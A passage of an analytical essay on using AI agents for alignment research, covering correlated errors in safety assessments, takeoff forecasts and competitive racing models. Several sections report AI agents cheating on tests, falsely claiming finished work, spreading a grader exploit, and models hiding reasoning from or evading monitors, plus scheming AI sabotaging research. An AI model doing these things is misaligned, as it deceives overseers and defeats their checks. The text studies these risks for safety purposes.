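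Bowkis and colleagues call both steps "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, but people can often judge the result anyway. Few people could define what makes a picture contain a bus, but they can all tell whether it does. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could keep testing the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

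That seems too strong for the early steps of the plan. If a company wrongly clears a weak model, people notice when it misbehaves, and little harm follows, much as happened with the models of early 2025. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument applies fully from the first generation of models that could do irreversible harm, and people may not know in advance which generation that is.

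### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make errors of judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect those of AI researchers to be worse. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that judges miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, safety solutions for superintelligent systems may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

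The problem gets worse when agents also design the measures. If one agent invents a flawed score and a thousand others work to raise it, the flaw affects all of their results.

Models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written safety research contains more undetected errors than human research does. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that it does, but no experiment to support them.

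### Ten studies that share an assumption

The problem with pooling is easier to see with numbers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a new model isn't scheming and all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A study never raises a false alarm, but it misses a scheming model 30% of the time. If *m* is the chance that every study so far would have missed a scheming model, then after nothing but clean results:

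chance of scheming = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)

After one clean result, *m* is 0.3 and the chance of scheming falls to 7%. If the studies' errors are independent, each further clean result multiplies *m* by 0.3, so after ten the chance of scheming is about one in 680,000.

Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case every study clears the model even if it is scheming. If the theory is true, each study independently misses a scheming model about 22% of the time. Each study still has a 30% chance overall of missing one, so a reviewer who checks the papers one at a time won't notice a difference. But *m* can't fall below 0.1, however many studies there are, because they all miss a scheming model if the theory is false.

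| Clean results | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming if all studies share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Treating the ten papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 16,000, even though no paper contains a mistake beyond its stated uncertainty. Ninety more papers of the same kind would make no difference. One more study that doesn't depend on the theory, and is no more reliable than the others, would cut the risk from 2.4% to 0.7%. When AI makes research easier, people should use the freed resources to gather different kinds of evidence before gathering more of the same.

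To pool the findings of several studies, people have to know what the studies have in common. Sometimes this is obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Other links are hidden, and links can also appear suddenly if a new model has an ability that a whole set of papers assumed models lacked. People could ask an agent to pick out a few key studies, which would make the pooling simpler, but they would then rely on the agent's choice.

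Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training data. They may think alike, as Anthropic's agents seemed to when they kept proposing the same remedy for sycophancy.

### How one cheat becomes many

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up the same bad practice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test. Making the code pass anyway broke the instructions and counted as cheating.

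Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Only 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% did when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

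When an honest agent warned its teammates about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20% of them went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

The setting was artificial, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem involved a test that no honest solution could pass. Models also differed a great deal, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

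Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents were told not to cheat, 14% did, while about a quarter reported the cheating.

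When AI agents build on each other's results, as Anthropic's did, one accepted cheat could introduce the same flaw into all their work. The danger for safety research is that people will count the flawed findings as independent confirmations.

### Ways to check the work

People can't fix these problems just by grading agents on their safety assessments, because human grades are unreliable for this sort of work. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives, one of which is to train agents on related tasks that are easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing.

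The other alternative is scalable oversight, in which people might break a hard question into parts they can judge, or have two AI systems debate it until the dispute narrows to a single checkable point. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods fall short because some parts will still need difficult judgement, and because the methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated. One of their proposals is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score these by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer correlations to account for.

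Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, was more hopeful. He distinguished checking an AI's output from checking the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it, while someone who can't follow the mathematics can still ask who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it.

Anyone who thinks humans could solve alignment unaided must think they would recognise a solution. But checking an AI's research may not be enough to trust it. Carlsmith observes that researchers usually also know that their colleagues are trying to do good work, and they may have no such assurance about an AI. Researchers also disagree about which human alignment research is good. AI assistance would help them judge, though he doubts that it could enable a crowd of untrained people to assess new work in string theory. He is hopeful because, to begin with, people only have to judge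 research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's.

Checking the process means finding out whether an AI stays reliable on work that people can't grade. Researchers could train it on the easiest physics problems, test it on slightly harder ones they can still grade, and use the trend to predict how it will do on problems they can't. They could also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Checking the process and checking the output depend on each other. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi because few people could invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove nothing because it could easily have invented it.

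Carlsmith also proposes testing the checks in fields where somebody knows the answer. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with its help. Or researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether readers who missed them at first can catch them with AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar exercises, including one in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another looks for them.

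These exercises seem to be the best available way to learn how many errors get past reviewers, a figure the debate lacks. But a method that works for string theory may not work for alignment, where the hardest questions are hard partly because nobody knows the answers. A scheming AI could also help honestly in the exercise and cheat in the real work. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were very unlikely to be scheming, and he hoped that the first models able to do expert research would resemble them. If those models turned out to be schemers, he would first look for another plan. Using them anyway "should scare us", he wrote, and would require checks on their output good enough to make up for the loss of trustworthy evidence about how they produced it.

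Carlsmith comes closest to disagreeing directly with Bowkis and colleagues over the safety assessment. He grants that the final argument for the safety of an expert-level AI researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues think this is the step where correlated errors cause harm. The invented example supports Bowkis and colleagues on how large the error could be, but it doesn't show that careful people would make it, and people who look for shared assumptions will find some of them.

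### Oversight is getting harder

Checks on the process need evidence of what an AI is doing while it works. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, so the term covers mistakes as well as misconduct. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade as AI improves. The institute has since tested new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

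One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets people or other AI systems read it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, and in weakly protected simulations they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

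凤凰网 adds that models still struggle to keep information out of very long stretches of reasoning, and that AISI gave no figure for how often any of this happens in ordinary use and still considers monitoring useful. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes oversight more important just as it becomes harder. The monitor in Anthropic's study relied partly on written reasoning to find cheating, so with future models, finding little cheating that way will be weaker evidence that the rest of the work is honest.

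### Which safety work holds up

Work that a machine can check, such as formal verification, is the easiest to trust, because a sound checker rejects false proofs whether they result from honest error or sabotage. A scheming AI could still deliberately do less than it can. Carlsmith is also less worried about evaluating AI's work on forecasting, computer security and chip monitoring than about evaluating its alignment research.

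People can also trust evidence of danger fairly well, because they can make an agent demonstrate any flaw it claims to have found. If it says that a certain prompt makes a model leak private data, a person can try the prompt. If an agent reports finding no flaws, people have nothing to try and must trust that it searched thoroughly and honestly. They can therefore trust AI more when it argues against releasing a model than when it argues for release, and a false alarm mostly wastes time.

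Alignment experiments are in between. Hidden benchmarks like Anthropic's protect well against honest error. The protection would be stronger if people chose the measures and repeated the important experiments with other techniques and another developer's models, so that the experiments shared fewer assumptions. If the AI might be sabotaging the research, the results can be trusted only as far as the hidden tests would detect it.

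AI's work is hardest to trust in conceptual research and the overall safety assessment, because nobody has a reliable way to check either. AI can suggest arguments and look for flaws in them, but people have to judge what the evidence shows as a whole, and better agents don't much reduce the time this takes. As the rest of the work gets faster, companies will be tempted to leave this judgment to AI as well, and an unnoticed error in it can lead directly to the release of a dangerous model.

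## How much time lies between useful AI and dangerous AI

People need time to judge AI's safety research for themselves while AI is still too weak to overpower them. Carlsmith calls this window the "sweet spot". Forecasters disagree about how long it will last because some expect AI to surpass every human expert within about a year, while others expect that to take more than a decade.

### What opens and closes the window

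Carlsmith defines the window as opening when the most capable AI systems could radically improve safety work, if people managed to get them to do it, and closing when the most capable systems could disempower humanity despite safeguards. How long it stays open depends on how far apart these two levels of capability are and how fast developers get from one to the other.

Suppose getting from useful AI to dangerous AI takes two years of progress at the 2024 pace. It would take one year at the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, and about ten weeks at ten times the 2024 pace. If people need two months to learn what they can trust a new model with, they would have less than two of those ten weeks left for useful work.

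Better safeguards would lengthen the time between useful AI and dangerous AI, and AI could help build those safeguards. AI may also become useful for some jobs earlier than for others. For example, it might be able to help rival developers reach agreements before it can do good alignment research, and the agreements could then give that research more time.

Carlsmith isn't sure that people will benefit from the window between useful and dangerous AI. It may not exist, because any AI able to transform safety work might already be able to overpower humanity. AI agents have run useful alignment experiments and proved security properties of real software while people stayed in control, which is some evidence that the window exists. But these jobs are narrow and fall well short of the radical improvement in Carlsmith's definition.

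The window could also be too short to matter, as in the ten-week case. Even if it lasts long enough, people might fail to get useful work from the models because they can't tell good research from bad, the models do worse work than they can, or companies devote too little computing power to safety. People might also not recognise that the window has opened. In Wiblin's interview, Cotra called for early warning systems and a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates.

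Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research well before it can do good safety research. Developers would then already be moving quickly through the period between useful and dangerous AI when safety researchers first got substantial help. This seems the most likely problem, because AI agents do best at work that can be clearly scored, and capabilities research has more of that work than safety research does.

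### When to use a limited pause

Carlsmith argues for saving a limited pause for the window. Suppose AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast before the window opens and five times as fast inside it. A one-year pause would then produce as much research as 18 months without AI if it came before the window, and as much as 60 months if it came inside.

A pause inside the window is also more dangerous than an earlier one, because the AI systems are closer to being able to overpower people, and anyone who breaks the pause can use them to advance capabilities quickly. Developers would need to recognise the window soon after it opens. If it lasts ten weeks and they recognise it six weeks late, they have lost most of the time they were saving the pause for.

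The argument assumes that pausing early uses up some of the ability to pause later. The practice and infrastructure from early pauses may instead make later ones easier, as Carlsmith allows. Suppose each month of early pause costs one month of later pause, but the experience gives back *g* months. With the speeds above, the early month is worth more when

1.5 + 5*g* > 5

which means that *g* must exceed 0.7. If AI inside the window made safety research twenty times as fast, *g* would have to exceed 0.925. The more useful AI is expected to become, the stronger the case for saving the pause. But if early restraint costs nothing later, there is no reason to save it.

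### If the acceleration compounds

Forecasters often use "takeoff" to mean different events. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring it by how fast physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots advance once AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields. The speed is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that these fields make in each calendar year.

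In a fast takeoff, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. In a slow takeoff, AI first has to automate the factories and supply chains it depends on. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but people see signs of the change earlier. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will only speed up research somewhat or keep it from stagnating.

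Cotra's November 2026 extrapolation leads to a fast takeoff. She starts from Anthropic's doubled pace, which she thinks requires a labour uplift of about ten times, so that researchers do in about a month what used to take a year. The uplift should grow as AI improves, so the same work will soon take even less time. Faster research then improves AI sooner, which raises the uplift again. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

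Because discoveries get harder over time, AI's boost to researchers' productivity has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace of progress, and it has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and each further "old year" of progress (as much as developers used to make in a year) multiplies the pace by *k*. The time needed for *X* old years of progress is then

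time in years = (1 − *k*^−*X*) / (2 ln *k*)

or simply *X*/2 if the pace stays constant. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, so the table gives results for ten and twenty old years.

| Change in pace with each old year of progress | Time for ten old years | Time for twenty old years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 8.9 years | 34 years |
| Stays the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| Rises by 10% | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
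| Rises by 20% | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Rises by 40% | 17 months | 18 months |
| Doubles | 9 months | 9 months |

The distance to superintelligence matters a great deal if progress doesn't compound, but hardly at all if it compounds strongly, because developers then cover the second ten years' worth of progress in a few weeks or less. For superintelligence to arrive within a year in this model, each year's worth of progress at the old pace has to raise the pace by about 65%. We can't tell from Anthropic's average pace since October 2025 whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period.

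### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

| Method | Does it let automation speed up progress further? | Superhuman AI researcher |
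|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | No | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI automates Anthropic's research | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | No | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 (median) |

Three of these four methods don't need compounding, so someone who doubts Cotra's extrapolation could still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028. AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything would be a further step, which the group gives a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. Both figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

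In another run of the full model, the group required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November, which moved the forecast later. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, those six months contained about a year of progress at the old pace, so the pace rose by about 40% for each such year of progress. In the simple model above, that gives ten years of progress at the old pace in 17 months. The May figure is an assumption, though, and a rise between two dates doesn't show that the trend will continue.

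Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, is more confident than most. On a podcast with Ege Erdil, he said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 and would probably lead to much faster progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Kokotajlo's view as a better than even chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of a narrower milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, by the same date. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

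The group's record doesn't clearly show whether its forecasts tend to be too early or too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own earlier scenario, in which AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. But in the first months of 2026, coding agents improved faster than the forecasters expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts that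 move by a year or more within a few months are a poor basis for any plan that depends on the date.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a different reason, which was how quickly AI became good at mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want theories that help them understand, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. AI could therefore take the research a long way by searching persistently among known ideas. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

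Epoch AI's test is a reason for caution because its agents couldn't match a recent human method, even with a clear score to aim for. Patel may be right about how much progress comes from persistent searching, but those agents couldn't yet produce all of that progress.

### Where the feedback loop could weaken

Davidson divides the loop that Cotra extrapolates into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour. The extra labour adds to total research effort, even if computing power for experiments stays the same. The extra effort produces more capable AI, even though discoveries get harder. Progress accelerates only if the three links together are strong enough.

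METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first link most, because AI seemed to supply much more labour after only about two years of progress at the old pace. They changed his view of the second link only slightly. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the extreme view that extra labour barely helps is probably wrong. But computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs than companies can yet afford. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

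*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the third link could accelerate progress. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so a feedback loop could overcome the growing difficulty of discoveries. Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The larger workforce would finish it in three quarters of the time, and the doubling after that would come sooner still. If the next doubling took 2.5 times as much work, it would take 25% longer and progress would slow. The paper treats fixed computing power as a major obstacle.

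*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* falls between the sceptics and those who expect extreme speed. It predicts that AI progress will accelerate significantly further around the time AI surpasses top humans in science and engineering, though its results depend heavily on guesswork. Even that much acceleration would leave less time to use AI for safety research before it becomes dangerous, just when it is most helpful.

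The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he estimates that accounting for the extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

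Tadepalli also tests whether a large labour uplift is believable. By the same formula, a sevenfold uplift makes software research about 2.9 times as fast, and losing 91% of experimental computing power would cancel that gain. If its uplift were that large, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its AI models, and he doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, which implies an uplift of about 1.3.

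That comparison is a weaker objection than it seems, because OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use its best models instead of GPT-5.2. The figure therefore leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave them. The point about chips is stronger. If more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration, AI has sped up research less than Cotra assumes, and a company can't keep doubling its chips as easily as it copies software.

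### The slow view

The best-known case for a slow transition came before most of this evidence. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They class AI with electricity and the internet as important but normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society gradually, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will have time to adapt.

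Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and getting people to adopt the products. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, a company might train a better medical model in a month, but somebody still has to build a product with it, regulators have to approve the product, and hospitals have to test it and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation of the economy to take decades. Over that time, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

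The news from Anthropic therefore weakens the slow view less than it might seem to. METR measured how fast a company invents better models, and a doubling of that pace is weak evidence of how fast hospitals, banks or armies will adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty. They present the slow view as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

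Erdil sees around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power, making perhaps ten years' progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that. He still expects a lot from AI in 2027, including systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

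Tadepalli adds that even a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to superhuman AI in other fields, because developers may need data that can only come from those fields, such as the results of slow physical work. METR's findings don't bear on this question.

On the slow view, the stepwise argument does not depend on a sudden burst of automated safety research. Each generation of models stays in use long enough for researchers to find failures that take months of ordinary use to appear, and to correct them before the next generation. People can check the work themselves, and legislators can respond to harms they have seen. In the earlier worked example, safety took six years of research and three years of institutional change. If that work began now, it would finish around the end of 2035 without help from AI, several years before Erdil's median date.

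The slow view is weakest in assuming that AI becomes dangerous only as society adopts it. A company could use its AI mostly for AI and chip research, earn just enough to keep going, and put off making good everyday assistants because later models would make that easier. Outsiders would see slow adoption until shortly before a sudden change. Defenders of the slow view should therefore watch for companies letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That is already a hint of this change, though leading a research task is still a long way from controlling a budget.

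### Where safety costs the most

The window between useful AI and dangerous AI has a distinct start and end, but how much people have to invest in safety to use AI without disaster may rise and fall more gradually as AI becomes more capable. Safety researchers call this investment the "safety tax".

The tax is plausibly low for the first AI systems about as clever as people. They would struggle to gather enough power to threaten everybody, or to set up a secret research laboratory with enough chips to compete. They might try to steer the company that runs them, but the company can look for this and switch them off. The tax may also be fairly low for very advanced systems, because by then researchers should have found designs that think safely without constant supervision and had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems.

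The worst period would then come in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence. Such systems could do catastrophic harm, but the science of aligning them would still be immature. Automated capabilities research is also most likely to get far ahead of automated safety research in this period, because AI may be superhuman at research with clear measures of success but still poor at research that takes philosophical judgement. Earlier, people still drive the automation of both fields, so neither can get too far ahead. Later, AI can probably do both well, and progress in each depends on how people divide the computing power.

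AI help can change the tax as well as companies' ability to meet it. Suppose a company at the peak has to devote as much effort to safety as to capabilities, which makes the tax 50% of its research effort, but it is willing to devote only 20%. If AI makes safety effort twice as productive relative to capabilities effort, the tax falls to 33%. Safety effort has to become four times as productive for the tax to fall to 20%. If AI instead makes capabilities effort twice as productive relative to safety effort, the tax rises to 67%. Better negotiation tools could also help by letting rival companies agree to devote more effort to safety.

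This account is speculative, and nobody has measured the tax at any level. A new type of AI could make earlier alignment methods useless, and then the tax might not fall again. But if the peak is real, a company can be safe with today's models, devote the same share of its effort to safety for years, and still fail later. It would have to prepare to increase that share before the tax rises, and a fast takeoff would leave it very little time to notice the increase.

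### The same gain under different forecasts

How much AI helps safety depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If AI makes safety research four times as fast, the six years of research in the worked example shrink to 1.5, and safety is ready after 4.5 years instead of nine.

| Time until dangerous AI | Safety without AI help | Safety with research four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years late | 3.5 years late |
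| 6 years | 3 years late | 1.5 years early |
| 13 years | 4 years early | 8.5 years early |

The first row is close to Kokotajlo's forecast, if AI becomes dangerous soon after it automates AI research, and the last is close to Erdil's median. With one year left, no gain in research speed is enough, because institutional change alone takes three years. A gain is also a bad sign in that case, since it suggests that AI is speeding up capabilities research and shortening the takeoff. With thirteen years left, safety is ready in time even without the gain, which only adds to the margin. AI help determines whether safety is ready in time only if dangerous AI is between 4.5 and nine years away and the help doesn't bring that date much closer.

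This explains why people can agree about how productive AI makes researchers and still disagree about what to do. Cotra similarly argues that if takeoff is fast, slowing down by a year or two might give people time to absorb technology from 2100 before they have to deal with technology from 2200. If AI makes research only modestly faster, there is much less to absorb, and a delay mainly postpones the benefits.

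A slow median forecast still leaves a considerable risk of a fast takeoff. Even Erdil's estimate would mean a 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029, which in the worked example is too soon to solve safety, with or without AI help. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that society needs a plan that makes sense whether takeoff is fast or slow. Mowshowitz wants plans that don't depend on having time after 2027 but still work if the crucial events come later. Starting the slow institutional work now meets both conditions better than waiting for clearer forecasts, because people can't make up the lost years later and the work would still be useful in 2040.

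## How developers divide the gains, and whether they can slow down

AI companies give up little by starting institutional work early, but giving safety researchers more computing power uses chips that could have served customers or trained a better model. So even if AI could speed up safety research as much as capabilities research, someone would still have to assign it to safety work, or slow capabilities research until safety research catches up.

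### How much safety gets now

The best-known figure for safety's share of computing power is still the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, but according to Kahn's sources, its safety team never received anything near that. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total shrank as the company bought more chips. If the total doubled every year, a fifth would become a fortieth after three years.

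In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public, but gave no number. Anthropic has since published a snapshot of how it allocates computing power, and expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down. METR never finished checking how the company splits that power between capabilities and safety. There seems to be no independently checked figure for the share of computing power that any leading developer devotes to safety, and no regular figure at all for the share of staff, so anyone modeling the division has to start from guesses.

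### Why competing companies go so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, so the work is a small example of AI speeding up research on AI policy.

In the model, each company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Takeoff starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, capability rises from 0 to 1 at a pace given by:

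pace of capability = research productivity × (share for capabilities research × total computing power)^0.5

Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast. Research productivity rises as AI improves, reaching ten times its starting level by the end of takeoff. Total computing power doubles every six months.

A company going at full speed is assumed to put 50% of its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, leaving 45% for customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. None of these figures is a measurement.

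Gan's main result is that three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, while the rule that would be best for them jointly stretches it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If *x* is the share of computing power for capabilities research and *T* the length of takeoff in months, Gan's equations give

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

The table uses this formula to show how hard companies would have to brake.

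| Share for capabilities research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 5% | 33 months |
| 1% | 46 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

Halving the share of computing power spent on capabilities research delays the end of takeoff by only four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later level. To stretch takeoff to 69 months, companies would have to cut that share to 0.06%, giving up nearly all capabilities research. Even 0.06% would eventually be a lot of computing power, since the total would have grown about 2,900-fold. Growth seems unlikely to continue at that rate for almost six years, and if it slowed, takeoff would last even longer.

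Safety's share stays at 5% under the common rule, so the whole reduction in risk comes from extra time. If companies keep racing but raise safety's share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because Gan assumes such strongly diminishing returns that five times the share makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. With a 5% share, safety research has cut the danger from a model of any given ability to about 20% of what it would otherwise be by the end of an 18-month takeoff. Raising the share to 25% would cut it to about 8%, while keeping the share at 5% for 69 months would cut it to less than 0.3%.

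That comparison relies on Gan's baseline assumption that better AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Optimists and pessimists disagree about this assumption, and the 54% is too pessimistic for anyone who expects AI to help both kinds of research.

Gan attributes most of the speed to competition for commercial leadership. A company that speeds up improves its chance of beating its rivals, but it counts only its own third of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies. Ending the competition would close more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, even if companies still ignored the risk to each other. Competition explains less of the gap if companies start counting the full risk before the competition ends. Averaged over the two orders, it explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk of catastrophe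 at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The share attributed to the contest between companies depends most on the assumption that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities research. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes this their best choice, and so attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives can't explain. But a company might also race because its managers think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of the contest would make spending half the best choice. Cotra's extrapolation implies a takeoff roughly that fast.

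### A promise about danger and a promise about delay

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways the US government could slow companies down. AI Futures Project thinks the government could start using them with almost no preparation. The government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could require companies to do AI research with models at least nine months old. Or it could cap the risk of existential catastrophe at, say, 1% per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

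The minimum shares would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, which by Gan's formula would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 33. They would also give safety five times its assumed share.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each level of capability by no more than a year. The one-year limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. The government has to make both promises before it knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

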